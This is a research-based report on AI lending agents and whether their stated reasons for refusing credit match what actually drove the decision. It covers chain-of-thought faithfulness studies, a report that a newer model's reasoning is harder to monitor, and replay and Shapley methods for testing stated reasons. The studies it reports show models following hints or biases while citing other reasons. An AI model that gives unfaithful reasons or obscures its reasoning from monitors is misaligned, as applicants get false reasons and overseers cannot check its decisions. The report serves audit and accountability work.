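An attribution for the scoring model explains only the 8.1% default estimate, which that model produced before the language model read the file. The overdrafts and the letter about the employment gap were not inputs to the scoring model, so they cannot appear on the list, however much they influenced the language model. Researchers have begun to calculate Shapley values over whole agent runs by treating the agent's steps as the players and rerunning the agent many times.

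## Whether a language model reports its real reasons

Rerunning an agent many times is expensive. Asking the language model for reasons is much cheaper, and it will write some whenever it is asked. In the example it has already written "insufficient length of credit history". The phrase is close to "limited credit experience", an entry on the CFPB's checklist, and an employee skimming the file would probably let it through. The lender may copy it into the notice only if the length of the credit history was one of the main reasons for the refusal.

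Experiments on other tasks suggest that a model's account of its own decision usually contains some information about how it decided. But the account sometimes leaves out the factor that mattered most, and it reads equally well with or without that factor.

### Reasoning, explanation and cause

A language model produces text in small pieces and computes each piece from all the text before it, including its own. Many current models write out some working before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought (CoT). This working can affect the answer because it comes first, but an explanation written after the answer cannot have affected it. By then the model has already written "deny", and it continues with something that fits the denial and the applicant's file.

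If a lender's form has the agent fill in the decision field before the reason field, the reason is an after-the-fact explanation. Putting the reason field first lets the reason influence the decision but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Suppose the agent in the example wrote in its working that deposits of $3,900 give a ratio of 50.1%, that the policy therefore requires compensating factors, and that the employment gap rules out the most obvious one. Suppose it then denied the loan and put "insufficient length of credit history" in the reason field. The two accounts disagree, and both could be wrong. The real cause is whatever in the file would have changed the outcome had it been different. For example, the model might refuse nearly everyone with two recent overdrafts, whatever its working contains.

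*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. A lender could easily treat it as an explanation too, since it reads like a loan officer thinking aloud.

### Planted hints

Nobody can look up a model's actual reasons, so researchers plant one in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues did this with cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models, now several generations old, chose the suggested answers more often and gave other reasons for them.

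In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and, where a hint changed the answer, checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail isn't a sign that a rationale is truthful. When further training led the models to use hints more often, they mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

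Young then gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models in 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Training method predicted this rate better than model size did. When the hint was an answer that the user seemed to favor, the average acknowledgment rate was 53.9%. The closest equivalent in a loan file would be a note that the branch recommends declining.

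A keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the reasoning but in only 28.6% of the final answers, so a lender that copies the final answer into a notice is using the less informative text. These percentages depend on how researchers classify an acknowledgment. Young applied three methods to the same cases and got rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint does not make a model's explanation false, since any short text omits most of what happened inside the model. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When the models had more room to write, they mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint could change the answer through the written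 reasoning even when that reasoning never mentioned it.

Their objection is fair as a point about research, but it does not help a lender much. A notice has to include the principal reasons, so a true account that omits one of them is still a bad basis for a notice.

Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) avoids them by looking for contradictions, such as when a model gives the same answer to two logically opposed questions and justifies it differently each time. Models that write out long reasoning did better on this test but were still not entirely faithful. A lender could see something similar if its agent called a three-year credit history too short for one applicant and adequate for another with a nearly identical file.

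### When a task needs the written working

METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, makes a good case for paying attention to a model's written reasoning. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR examines whether this reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice, and its experiments suggest that it might. METR compares the reasoning to a scratchpad. A model can follow a hint on a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, so its written reasoning may have little to do with its answer. But on a long task it needs somewhere to keep intermediate results, and it keeps them in the text.

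This distinction applies within a single credit decision. If the agent adds $1,520 and $434 in its working and divides the total by $3,900, the later steps depend on those figures, so their presence is decent evidence that the model used them. But the model can form a poor impression of an applicant from a letter without writing out its reasoning. The working is therefore a more reliable record of the arithmetic, which an ordinary program could have done, than of the judgment the lender bought the language model to make.

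*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) shows that monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail in some cases even when the model needed that reasoning to reach its answer. Newer models may also be harder to monitor. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found the model's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because GPT-6 Astra can better control what it writes there. A lender that validated an agent's rationales on one model would need to validate them again after an upgrade.

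### Comparing what a model cites with what moves it

A planted hint tests only one influence at a time. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compared the effect of each concept in a question with the model's explanations. A second language model listed the concepts, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrote the question with one concept changed or removed. The researchers ran every version 50 times, measured how far the answers shifted, and counted how often the explanations cited each concept.

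In an example adapted from Turpin's work, researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates, a man and a woman, was better qualified for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the woman, now the other candidate, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills, personality and age, but never gender.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' measured effects and how often the explanations cite them. A score of 1 means the two match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

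| | Questions designed to reveal social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Matton and colleagues used only 30 questions for each task, so the scores are rough. GPT-4o's 0.56 could plausibly be anything from 0.24 to 0.86. The individual cases are more informative. On one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer most, but none of its explanations mentioned it. They all cited the patient's vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect. A lending agent would be doing the same if it denied applicants because of employment gaps but cited their credit history.

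Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion after testing 18 newer models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a true explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Other language models served as the observers. Each saw a profile and the tested model's answer, then predicted that model's answer for a profile that differed in one or two details, once with the explanation and once without.

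The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has supplied 9 of the missing 30 points and scores 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of profiles, the models scored between 11% and 37%. The conclusion was the same when the observers read the models' working instead of their explanations. A model's explanation of itself scored 1.7 to 4.3 points higher than another model's explanation of the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. So models seem to have some access to how they decide.

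The same experiment gives lenders reasons for caution. For the best models, about two-thirds of the observers' mistakes remained. Some of these were unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently on another run, but this accounted for less than half of them in the two models that Mayne and colleagues checked. In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led every observer to the wrong prediction. The rate was between 6% and 8% for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

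In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose who would die in a car crash. It let the car go straight and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the potential victims, it swerved. In the task closest to lending, predicting people's incomes from census data, misleading explanations were no more common when the two profiles differed by sex or race.

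These figures do not estimate how many adverse action notices would be wrong, because a wrong prediction is not the same as a false reason. They are also averages, and the lender owes accurate reasons to each applicant. A method that helps observers on average does not identify which of 10,000 refusals came with a misleading explanation.

The studies disagree partly because they test different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* describes two tests. One keeps only the parts of the input that the explanation mentions and checks whether the model gives the same answer. The other deletes those parts and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose an applicant's file has three problems, each serious enough for a refusal, and the explanation mentions one. The explanation passes the first test because that problem alone leads to a refusal, but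 it fails the second because the other two still lead to a refusal when that problem is deleted.

### Studies of credit decisions

Few researchers have tested this on lending, and most of those who let a language model make the decision used a small one. None of the following studies compares the reason a strong current model gave for refusing a borrower with the measured effect of each item in the borrower's file on the decision. Researchers have also built multi-agent systems for credit assessment. The stated aims of one, *MASCA* (2025), are accuracy, fairness and adaptability rather than reporting the real reasons for a decision.

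*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a language model reports its real reasons for a credit decision. Three small open models estimated the chance that borrowers at the online lender LendingClub would repay, based on 21 facts about each loan. The researchers calculated SHAP values for 250 loans, which took about 440 model runs per loan, and compared them with the models' own statements about whether each fact raised or lowered the estimate.

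The models' statements often matched the measurements. All three models stated that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, and the SHAP values matched this for two of them, but for Gemma-2-9B, high ratios seemed to raise the estimated likelihood of repayment. A lender that relied on Gemma's statement could tell a heavily indebted applicant that their debts had hurt the application when the debts had helped it.

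The comparison has a weakness. AlMarri and colleagues asked the models about each fact in general, so the answers were the same for every borrower and reflect the models' beliefs about lending, not their explanations of any one decision. The models were also poor at underwriting. They scored between 0.61 and 0.67 at separating good loans from bad, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while an ordinary gradient-boosted model scored 0.73.

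In *Hidden in the Reasons*, four small open models decided real mortgage applications and chose from nine standard denial codes. The prompts gave the applicant's income, the loan amount, two financial ratios and some facts about the neighborhood, but nothing about the applicant's credit. A model adapted for finance still cited credit history in about half of the denials for some groups.

It also cited credit history more often when the same application came from a neighborhood with more minority residents, for example in 52.6% of refusals against 45.9% in one comparison in Georgia. If the models were objecting to the missing credit data, they could have used a separate code for incomplete applications. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, cited credit history more often for the minority areas only after the researchers told it to ignore the neighborhood.

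The researchers caution that the sparse prompts may have made the models rely more on the neighborhood. They also did not test the larger commercial models that lenders are more likely to use. Even so, "credit history" in the reason field doesn't show that the model had any information about the applicant's credit.

Language models explain a credit decision much more accurately when they are given the reasons than when they have to work them out. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, trained two ordinary scoring models on 39,239 LendingClub loans. When they gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the ranked factors behind a prediction, the language models almost always reproduced the right leading factors. When the language models had to work out the ranking themselves, their answers generally matched it poorly.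 In an example from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned SHAP values into a readable letter about a refused loan and got every value, direction and rank right.

Giving a language model the reasons doesn't guarantee that it will report them correctly, at least with a weak model. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave a model with only 2.7 billion parameters the main factors behind a 94% estimated chance of default. The borrower earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount. The model never mentioned the size of the loan, which was by far the largest factor, and it listed age, income and the purpose of the loan as raising the risk when all three had lowered it. This is a single case, but Pratama and Tseng point out that a program could have caught the errors by checking that the text included the largest factor, named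 only factors on the supplied list, and correctly said whether each one raised or lowered the risk.

A lender can therefore let a good language model word the reasons for a score-based refusal, as long as the lender checks the text against the list. The refusal in the example has no such list, because the language model made that decision itself.

An explanation can also be true but incomplete. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) collected 141,750 explanations that 20 models gave for denials already decided by fixed rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal, but the model mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

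Checking whether the stated reasons were correct was almost useless for finding explanations that left out too much to change the outcome, because the reasons they gave were usually correct. Asking a strong model whether acting on the explanation would change the outcome did find them. The newest commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave explanations that covered enough to change the outcome in 92% to 99% of the denials with several reasons, though most of the reasoning models did worse when there were four or more independent reasons. Asking for every rule that caused the denial improved the weaker models' explanations.

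If two rules each required a refusal, both would seem to be principal reasons, even though Regulation B does not require a notice to explain how to get approved.

### How a chain of steps adds errors

Most of these experiments involve one model and one prompt. In an agent, each step works from what earlier steps passed on, so the reason the last model gives can accurately explain that model's decision and still mislead the applicant.

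Summaries are one source of error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes how details can be lost in long coding sessions when models summarize earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI's remedy is to let the model keep notes as it goes. Suppose the bank-data tool in the example returned "net deposits, $3,900" and an intermediate summary recorded "income, $3,900". The final model compares that figure with the 45% limit, refuses the loan and writes "excessive obligations in relation to income". That is its actual reason, so a test of the final model would not detect the error introduced when the summary changed "net deposits" to "income".

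A model's stated reasons can also omit a failed tool call. A credit agent depends on many outside services, any of which may return an error or no data. If the request for the age of the applicant's oldest account times out, the model may treat the blank field as a short credit history. The notice would then list a short credit history as a reason for the decision, when the actual cause was the lender's technical fault.

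Some lenders will have one model decide and another write the reasons. The second model is given the file and the word "deny", and it writes whatever would usually justify refusing such a file. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations by a different model were nearly as useful to the observers as the deciding model's own. The second model's reasons will therefore often be right, but their wording won't show when they are wrong. An underwriter who has to write up an agent's refusal is in much the same position.

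A retrieved document can influence the decision the way a planted hint does. After reading about the employment gap, the agent might search the lender's policy for "gap in history" and retrieve a passage on short credit histories. The model could copy the phrase from the passage, or the passage could tip a borderline decision toward refusal. The hint experiments suggest that the model may not mention the passage in either case.

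Logs may not show how these errors spread. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a lender with four agents that each write to their own database. An investigator can see that the first agent found a credit score of 738 and a preliminary debt-to-income ratio of 32%, and that it recommended verifying the applicant's income. The records do not show how that finding affected the next agent. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) takes the more useful approach of looking for the stage at which applicants begin to fare differently, whether in scoring, scrutiny, approval or later processing. It simulates a credit analyst, a risk officer and a borrower advocate, followed by an underwriting review. The simulation concerns fairness between applicants, but a lender could record its agent's stages in the same way to trace a single refusal.

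### Where the reason in the example could have come from

The same five words could have reached the reason field in several ways.

| What happened | Whether the reason is true | What the notice should have named |
|---|---|---|
| The model found the credit history too short and refused the loan because of it | Yes | The length of the credit history |
| The model refused because of the debt-to-income ratio, then wrote a common reason for denial | No | Excessive obligations in relation to income |
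| A policy search supplied the phrase, but the overdrafts led to the refusal | No | Recent overdrafts |
| The request for the age of the oldest account failed, and the model treated the blank as a short history | No | That the lender could not obtain the information |

The lender's records could settle some of this. A failed request should appear as an error, and a retrieved passage should be in the text the model received. If the credit report shows accounts going back fifteen years, the reason is false regardless of how the model came to write it.

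If the history really is short, the lender may not be able to tell from the records which of the first two rows applies. In both, the model had read the credit report and written the same words. Written reasoning that discussed the credit history at length would be some evidence for the first row, but the model could have written the same reasoning for an applicant it was refusing over debt. To find out, the lender would have to rerun the file with a longer credit history and see whether the model still refuses.

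## Testing an agent's reasons by replaying the decision

A replay test reruns the agent on an applicant's file with one item changed, such as the length of the credit history. It measures what the agent does, so it doesn't depend on the agent's explanation. *DoVer* (2025), a method for debugging groups of AI agents, treats any explanation drawn from a log as an untested hypothesis until the system is rerun. A language model's stated reason for refusing credit should also count as a hypothesis until a replay tests it.

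### Logging the decision

The lender can replay only what it recorded. For each application, it needs to log the form, the uploaded documents and letter, its instructions to the model, the policy passages that the search returned, the score, and every tool call with its inputs and result, including errors. It also needs to log the model's exact version and settings, and its output. The most useful item is the full text that the language model received just before it decided, because that text contains all the information the model had about the applicant.

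Keeping such a log takes little time or storage. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe a tool that saves the input, output and model version each time an agent calls a model or another program. Recording added 23 millionths of a second per call and took up at most 1.44 kilobytes. Their test agents were tiny and used simulated models, so a real credit report would need more space, but storage is unlikely to stop a lender from keeping a log.

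Whether a lender can replay a decision depends on how it organizes its records as well as which records it keeps. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this on 44 runs of agents that develop trading strategies. All 44 decisions could be replayed when the files were arranged by stage and linked to one another, but none could when the same files were in no particular arrangement.

A log can also be wrong unnoticed. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analyzed 2,957 runs of agents on invented financial tasks. When the program that read the agent's answer could not find a decision, it filled in a default, and the log did not show which decisions were defaults. For some cases, the program had also replaced the tool results with empty lists. A lender whose software defaults to "deny" would send refusals that no model had decided on, and a replay could not explain them.

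### Freezing the file and rerunning it

The lender next freezes the logged material, so every rerun uses the credit report and bank data from the day of the decision. If the agent called its tools again, it would get current data, and the applicant may have paid off a card since then.

Testing a reason for denial requires running the model again on a changed file. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores each model response under a code computed from the entire request and returns the stored response whenever the same request comes up. An examiner could use it to see exactly what happened, but not to test whether a short credit history led to the denial, because a file with a longer history would be a new request with no stored response.

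The lender can keep the earlier steps as logged instead of rerunning them, change only the text the model sees at the final decision, and compare many answers to the original text with many answers to the changed text. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) recommends this for long tasks because full reruns are expensive and their later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the change.

The lender should first rerun the unchanged file many times and measure the denial rate, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. If the agent in the example denies the applicant in 95% of these reruns, the original denial was not a fluke, but it may still have been a mistake. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) points out that an agent can repeat a decision because it overlooks the same fact every time.

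### Replacing one finding at a time

Three findings in the file might have led to the refusal: the low income figure, the employment gap and the overdrafts. The lender replaces each in turn with a neutral value, one that would not count against an ordinary applicant. It also tests the stated reason. Suppose it changes the age of the applicant's oldest account from three years to fifteen. The rates below are invented.

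| Change to the file | Denial rate |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Bank deposits of $4,600, matching the form | 35% |
| No employment gap | 50% |
| No overdrafts | 85% |
| Oldest account fifteen years old | 95% |

In the replays, changing the income figure or the employment gap had a large effect on the decision, and changing the overdrafts had a small one. Lengthening the credit history made no difference, so the agent's stated reason, a short credit history, fails the test.

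One objection is that the other three findings may have been enough to lead to a denial by themselves, which would hide any effect of the short history. Such masking is common where decisions follow fixed rules. Arunkumar checked every possible case under seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance and student aid. Under six of the sets, removing one reason almost never reversed a denial that had two or more independent reasons.

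The lender can check for masking by making the other three findings neutral and leaving the credit history short. If the agent then refuses only 5% of the time, a short history alone is rarely enough for a refusal. It might still matter when combined with just one of the other findings, which the lender could test with more runs.

The reruns also produce new stated reasons, which can be checked against the applicant's file. If the model keeps writing "insufficient length of credit history" for an applicant with a fifteen-year-old account, it is repeating a stock phrase that doesn't fit the file. *Hidden in the Reasons* found that models gave extra reasons when an application came from a minority neighborhood, and that most of them were not reasons the real lender had given that applicant.

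### Dividing the refusal among the findings

Adding up the effects of replacing one finding at a time overstates their total effect. Replacing the income finding lowered the denial rate by 60 points, the employment gap by 45 and the overdrafts by 10. These add up to 115 points, more than the original denial rate of 95%. The findings reinforce one another, so replacing one also removes part of the others' effect.

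Shapley values, which lenders already use to explain scoring models, solve this by averaging over every order in which the findings could enter the file. The lender needs the denial rate for all eight combinations:

| Adverse findings left in the file | Denial rate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Income | 45% |
| Employment gap | 30% |
| Overdrafts | 10% |
| Income and employment gap | 85% |
| Income and overdrafts | 50% |
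| Employment gap and overdrafts | 35% |
| All three | 95% |

Three findings can be added in six orders. Income comes first in two of them and raises the rate by 40 points, from 5% to 45%. It adds 55 points in the order where it follows only the employment gap and 40 where it follows only the overdrafts. In the last two orders, it comes after both and adds 60. The average is (40 + 40 + 55 + 40 + 60 + 60) ÷ 6, or about 49 points. The same calculation gives 34 points for the employment gap and 7 for the overdrafts.

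| Finding | Rise when it is the only finding | Fall when the lender removes it from the full file | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Employment gap | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Overdrafts | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Total | 0.70 | 1.15 | 0.90 |

Only the Shapley values add up to 0.90, the difference between the 95% and 5% denial rates. All three columns rank the findings in the same order, so the lender doesn't have to choose between them here. The rankings can differ in other files, as they did for the scoring model in which two factors mattered only together. The income figure and the employment gap are principal reasons on any of these measures. The overdrafts are a doubtful case, because Regulation B sets no minimum share for a principal reason.

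The lender should measure how often the agent denies the application across replays. *AgentSHAP* (2025) instead calculates Shapley values for an agent's tools from how closely the agent's response without a tool resembles its usual response. That similarity would mislead a lender, because an approval and a refusal may share most of their wording.

### How many runs are enough

A denial rate from a limited number of runs is an estimate. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically strays by chance, of the gap between two rates *p* and *q* is:

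√[ p(1 − p) ÷ n + q(1 − q) ÷ n ]

Here *n* is the number of runs per setting. If the rates are 35% and 50%, 20 runs per setting give a standard error of about 15 points, as large as the difference between the rates. The lender would wrongly rank the employment gap above income about one time in six. With 200 runs, the standard error is about 5 points and this mistake is very unlikely.

Even a small test can detect a large effect. With 20 runs, the fall from 95% to 35% is about five times its standard error, so the lender can be confident that income mattered. Small tests are worse at showing that a factor didn't matter. If the lender got 95% with both the short and the long credit history after 20 runs each, the true rates could still differ by about 14 points, more than the effect of the overdrafts. With 200 runs each, the margin is about 4 points.

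Testing all eight combinations and the credit history 200 times each takes 1,800 runs. If a rerun of the final step cost 2 cents, that would be $36 per refusal, which is small next to a $12,000 loan, but 10,000 refusals would cost $360,000. The number of combinations also doubles with each finding, so ten findings would need 1,024 combinations. A lender can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders, or test only some refusals. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, outlines audits that would sample decisions, replay them, and report how often the replay matches and why it sometimes doesn't.

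### What can go wrong

Changing one fact can make the application unrealistic. If the lender deletes the bank data, its absence may itself look suspicious to the model. If the lender changes the total to $4,600 but leaves the individual deposits alone, it creates a new discrepancy. A longer credit history might also have lowered the 8.1% default estimate that the model receives. The lender can leave the estimate alone to test the history by itself, or recalculate it to test the history's whole effect, but it should record which it did.

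Two findings can carry the same information. The employment gap appears in the letter and also in the bank data, where the wages stop. If the lender removes it only from the letter, the denial rate may not change, and the gap will wrongly seem to have had no effect on the decision.

The income finding has a similar problem. Raising the deposits to $4,600 removes the mismatch with the form, but it also lowers the debt-to-income ratio from 50.1% to 42.5%, so the test can't show whether the notice should read "unable to verify income" or "excessive obligations in relation to income". The lender can instead lower the income on the form to $3,900, which removes the mismatch and keeps the ratio at 50.1%. If the agent still refuses about 95% of the time, the ratio was the reason for the refusal.

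A finding can change the agent's next tool call. Suppose the agent looked for overdrafts only because the deposits fell short of the stated income. If the figures had matched, it would not have looked, and the employment gap would have been the only finding. The denial rate without the income finding would then be 30%, not the 35% from the frozen file.

To catch this, the lender has to change the result at the step that produced it and let the agent continue from there. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) does this with agents that search for documents, because an edited log cannot show how an agent would have reacted. During the replay, the agent may request something that the log doesn't contain. Khatchadourian advises setting a rule for such requests in advance. Returning "no data" is a poor rule for credit, since the model may count the missing data against the applicant. Chawla and Koul's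 tool stops the replay if the agent performs a recorded step more or fewer times than it originally did, which at least alerts the lender.

Many lenders will use a language model that runs on a vendor's computers. The vendor may retire the model or, as *AI Agent Observability in Finance* warns, update it without notice. If an applicant asks for reasons or sues after that, replaying the decision on the new model would test a different model from the one that made it. To avoid this, a lender can run the test when it makes the decision and keep the results, or use a model it has its own copy of.

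### Whether chance can be a reason

In the example, the agent would have approved the same applicant with the same file one time in twenty. Lenders can reduce this randomness by setting a model to choose its most probable wording every time, but that doesn't always work. With this setting, two small models in *LLM Output Drift* (2025) were 100% consistent across repeated runs, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B reached 12.5%. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that hosted models vary because of how the vendor's computers round numbers and group requests, and that some of the most advanced models don't offer the setting at all.

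When a model is rerun on the same case, its decision can change as well as its wording. Khatchadourian ran four hosted models from 2025 three times on each of up to 50 invented compliance alerts. Depending on the model, all three decisions matched on only 68% to 82% of the alerts.

Regulation B does not seem to let a lender give chance as a reason for adverse action, because a random draw is not a factor the lender considered or scored. How much this matters depends on the applicant's file.

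For the file as logged, the income figure and the employment gap made a refusal very likely, and a notice that gives them as the reasons is accurate.

Suppose another applicant has no employment gap, and the agent refuses them half the time. Two people with identical files could get opposite answers, and every reason in the refused person's notice would also be true of the person who got the loan. The notice is probably still lawful, because the income figure raised the denial rate from 10% to 50% and so contributed to the refusal in the ordinary sense. But it would lead the applicant to try to improve their income, when reapplying with the same file would give them an even chance of approval.

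The hardest case is the file with none of the three findings, which the agent refuses 5% of the time. If 10,000 such people applied, the agent would refuse about 500, and the model would write a plausible reason for each refusal. The lender could not truthfully name any factor unless further tests found one. Without one, it would have no lawful notice to send, and the only sound course would be to reconsider the application.

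Loan officers are inconsistent too, and regulators have never made lenders disclose it. But a lender can't rerun a loan officer 200 times on the same file, as it can an agent. It can therefore measure an agent's inconsistency and reduce it, for example by running each file five times and using the majority decision. That would cut the 5% rates to about 0.1%, but an applicant with a 50% chance of approval would still have a 50% chance.

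*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) suggests rerunning the model with a changed prompt while reusing the random numbers behind each of its original word choices, so that chance doesn't affect the comparison. A lender could then find out whether this applicant would have got the loan if the deposits had matched the form. The lender would need control over the model's random draws, which vendors of hosted models generally don't give their customers.

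### Research on tracing an agent's result to a step

Researchers have mostly studied the related problem of finding the step where an agent went wrong. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 logs of failed runs by groups of agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the earliest mistake in each run whose correction would have made the run succeed. Language models that read the logs found the responsible agent 53.5% of the time at best, and the exact step 14.2% of the time.

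Later methods have done better on the same logs:

| Method | Correct step, short logs | Correct step, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning each task 20 times (2025) | 24% | 41% |
| Tracing how errors spread, without reruns (2026) | 50% | 33% |
| Recent commercial models reading the log (2026) | up to 52% | up to 39% |

The first row comes from *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025), which compares the steps that recur in failed runs with those in successful ones. Its method took about 105 minutes per case on average and needed the correct answer to tell failed runs from successful ones. A lender would not need the correct answer, because it can see whether each rerun ended in a refusal.

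The second row is from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to judge whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure. The third is from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. A lender that asks a current model to read its agent's log and name the decisive step should therefore expect a wrong answer about half the time, and more often for long logs.

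Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of seven small models. For one model, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. The model's internal activity therefore contained information about the cause that was missing from its answers.

These figures don't transfer directly to credit. The logs come from tasks with a right answer, and the researchers were looking for a mistake, whereas a credit refusal has causes even when it involves no mistake.

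Shah's method is closer to what a lender needs. It reruns the agent many times from one step onward and compares how often the bad outcome occurs, with a margin of error. Rerunning from an early step also repeats every later one, so a harmless early step can seem important. Shah therefore looks for the latest step from which rerunning still changes the outcome. This could reveal that an intermediate summary turned "net deposits" into "income", an error that changing the applicant's data would not expose. Shah tested the method only on artificial cases with known causes. In one case, two steps were equally responsible, and the method gave them Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45.

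Some methods don't allow enough for chance. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step, reruns the rest, and counts the step as a cause if any of several replacements turns a failure into a success. That rule works for programs that always give the same result. But an agent that approves 5% of the time by chance has about a 40% chance of approving at least once in ten reruns, even if none of the replacements mattered.

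### Showing how different data would change the result

In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, the Court of Justice of the EU thought it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. A replay test can supply that explanation. Because the test runs the system that made the decision, it also fits the court's demand for an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". If the example applicant lived in the EU, the lender could write: "If €4,600 a month had reached your account, as your form led us to expect, our system would probably have approved the loan."

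The word "probably" has to stay, because the agent still refused 35% of those reruns. The CJEU was discussing a credit profile, and a formula gives one definite result for each set of data, whereas an agent gives each possible result with some probability. For the applicant with even chances, the same data would also have led to a different result half the time, and an explanation that omitted this would arguably not describe the procedure the lender used. The court has not ruled on such a system, and it only said that the Vienna judges "could" find this kind of explanation good enough.

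The lender also chooses which changes to test and report. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that no single example can help a person both win approval and challenge the decision, and that the number of examples needed for a real challenge grows exponentially with the number of features that might be improper. An applicant who wants the loan needs to hear about the income figure, but one who suspects that the agent counted an illness against them needs a replay without the letter's sentence about it. A lender has little reason to volunteer that result, but a data protection authority could ask for it as long as the lender still has the file and the model.

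## Choosing what the language model may decide and writing the notice

A lender needs replay tests only because it lets a language model decide first and looks for the reasons afterward. It can avoid much of that work by giving the model a smaller role in the decision.

### Four ways to divide the work

The most cautious design is extraction only. The language model reads the pay slips, bank statements and letter and fills in fixed fields, and an ordinary program applies the lender's rules or scorecard to those fields. Suppose the lender accepts a debt-to-income ratio above 45% only if the applicant has twelve months of unbroken employment. In the example, the program would calculate a ratio of 50.1%, find the three-month gap and refuse the loan. The lender would know both reasons for certain, because the program would have approved the loan if either problem had been absent. The drawback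 is that nobody considers the applicant's explanation of the gap.

In an approve-only design, the program applies the limits, and the language model may approve people who fail them but can never refuse anyone. If the model rarely makes exceptions, the limit an applicant failed is a fair explanation for the refusal. If it approves 3 in 100 applicants over the debt limit, the limit is why the lender refused the other 97. The agent in the example makes exceptions more often. In the invented replays, it approved the loan 55% of the time when the income figure was the only finding against the applicant. The debt limit alone would therefore not explain the refusal. The employment gap would belong in the notice too, and the lender would need replay tests to know that.

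Exceptions can also hide discrimination, since every notice could accurately cite the debt limit while the exceptions went mostly to one group. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) used prompts that kept an applicant's finances the same and changed only the description of the person's sex, race, age, citizenship and education. The ratings depended on the description, and white men without degrees received the lowest.

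In a tested-denial design, the language model refuses applicants, and the reasons for each refusal come from replay tests. In a human-decision design, the agent assembles the file and an underwriter decides.

| Design | How well the lender knows the actual reasons | What the lender gives up | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction only | Exactly, given the extracted facts | Any weighing of letters and unusual cases | Checking the extracted fields |
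| Approve only | Well, if exceptions are rare | The model's ability to spot risks that the rules miss | Auditing the exceptions |
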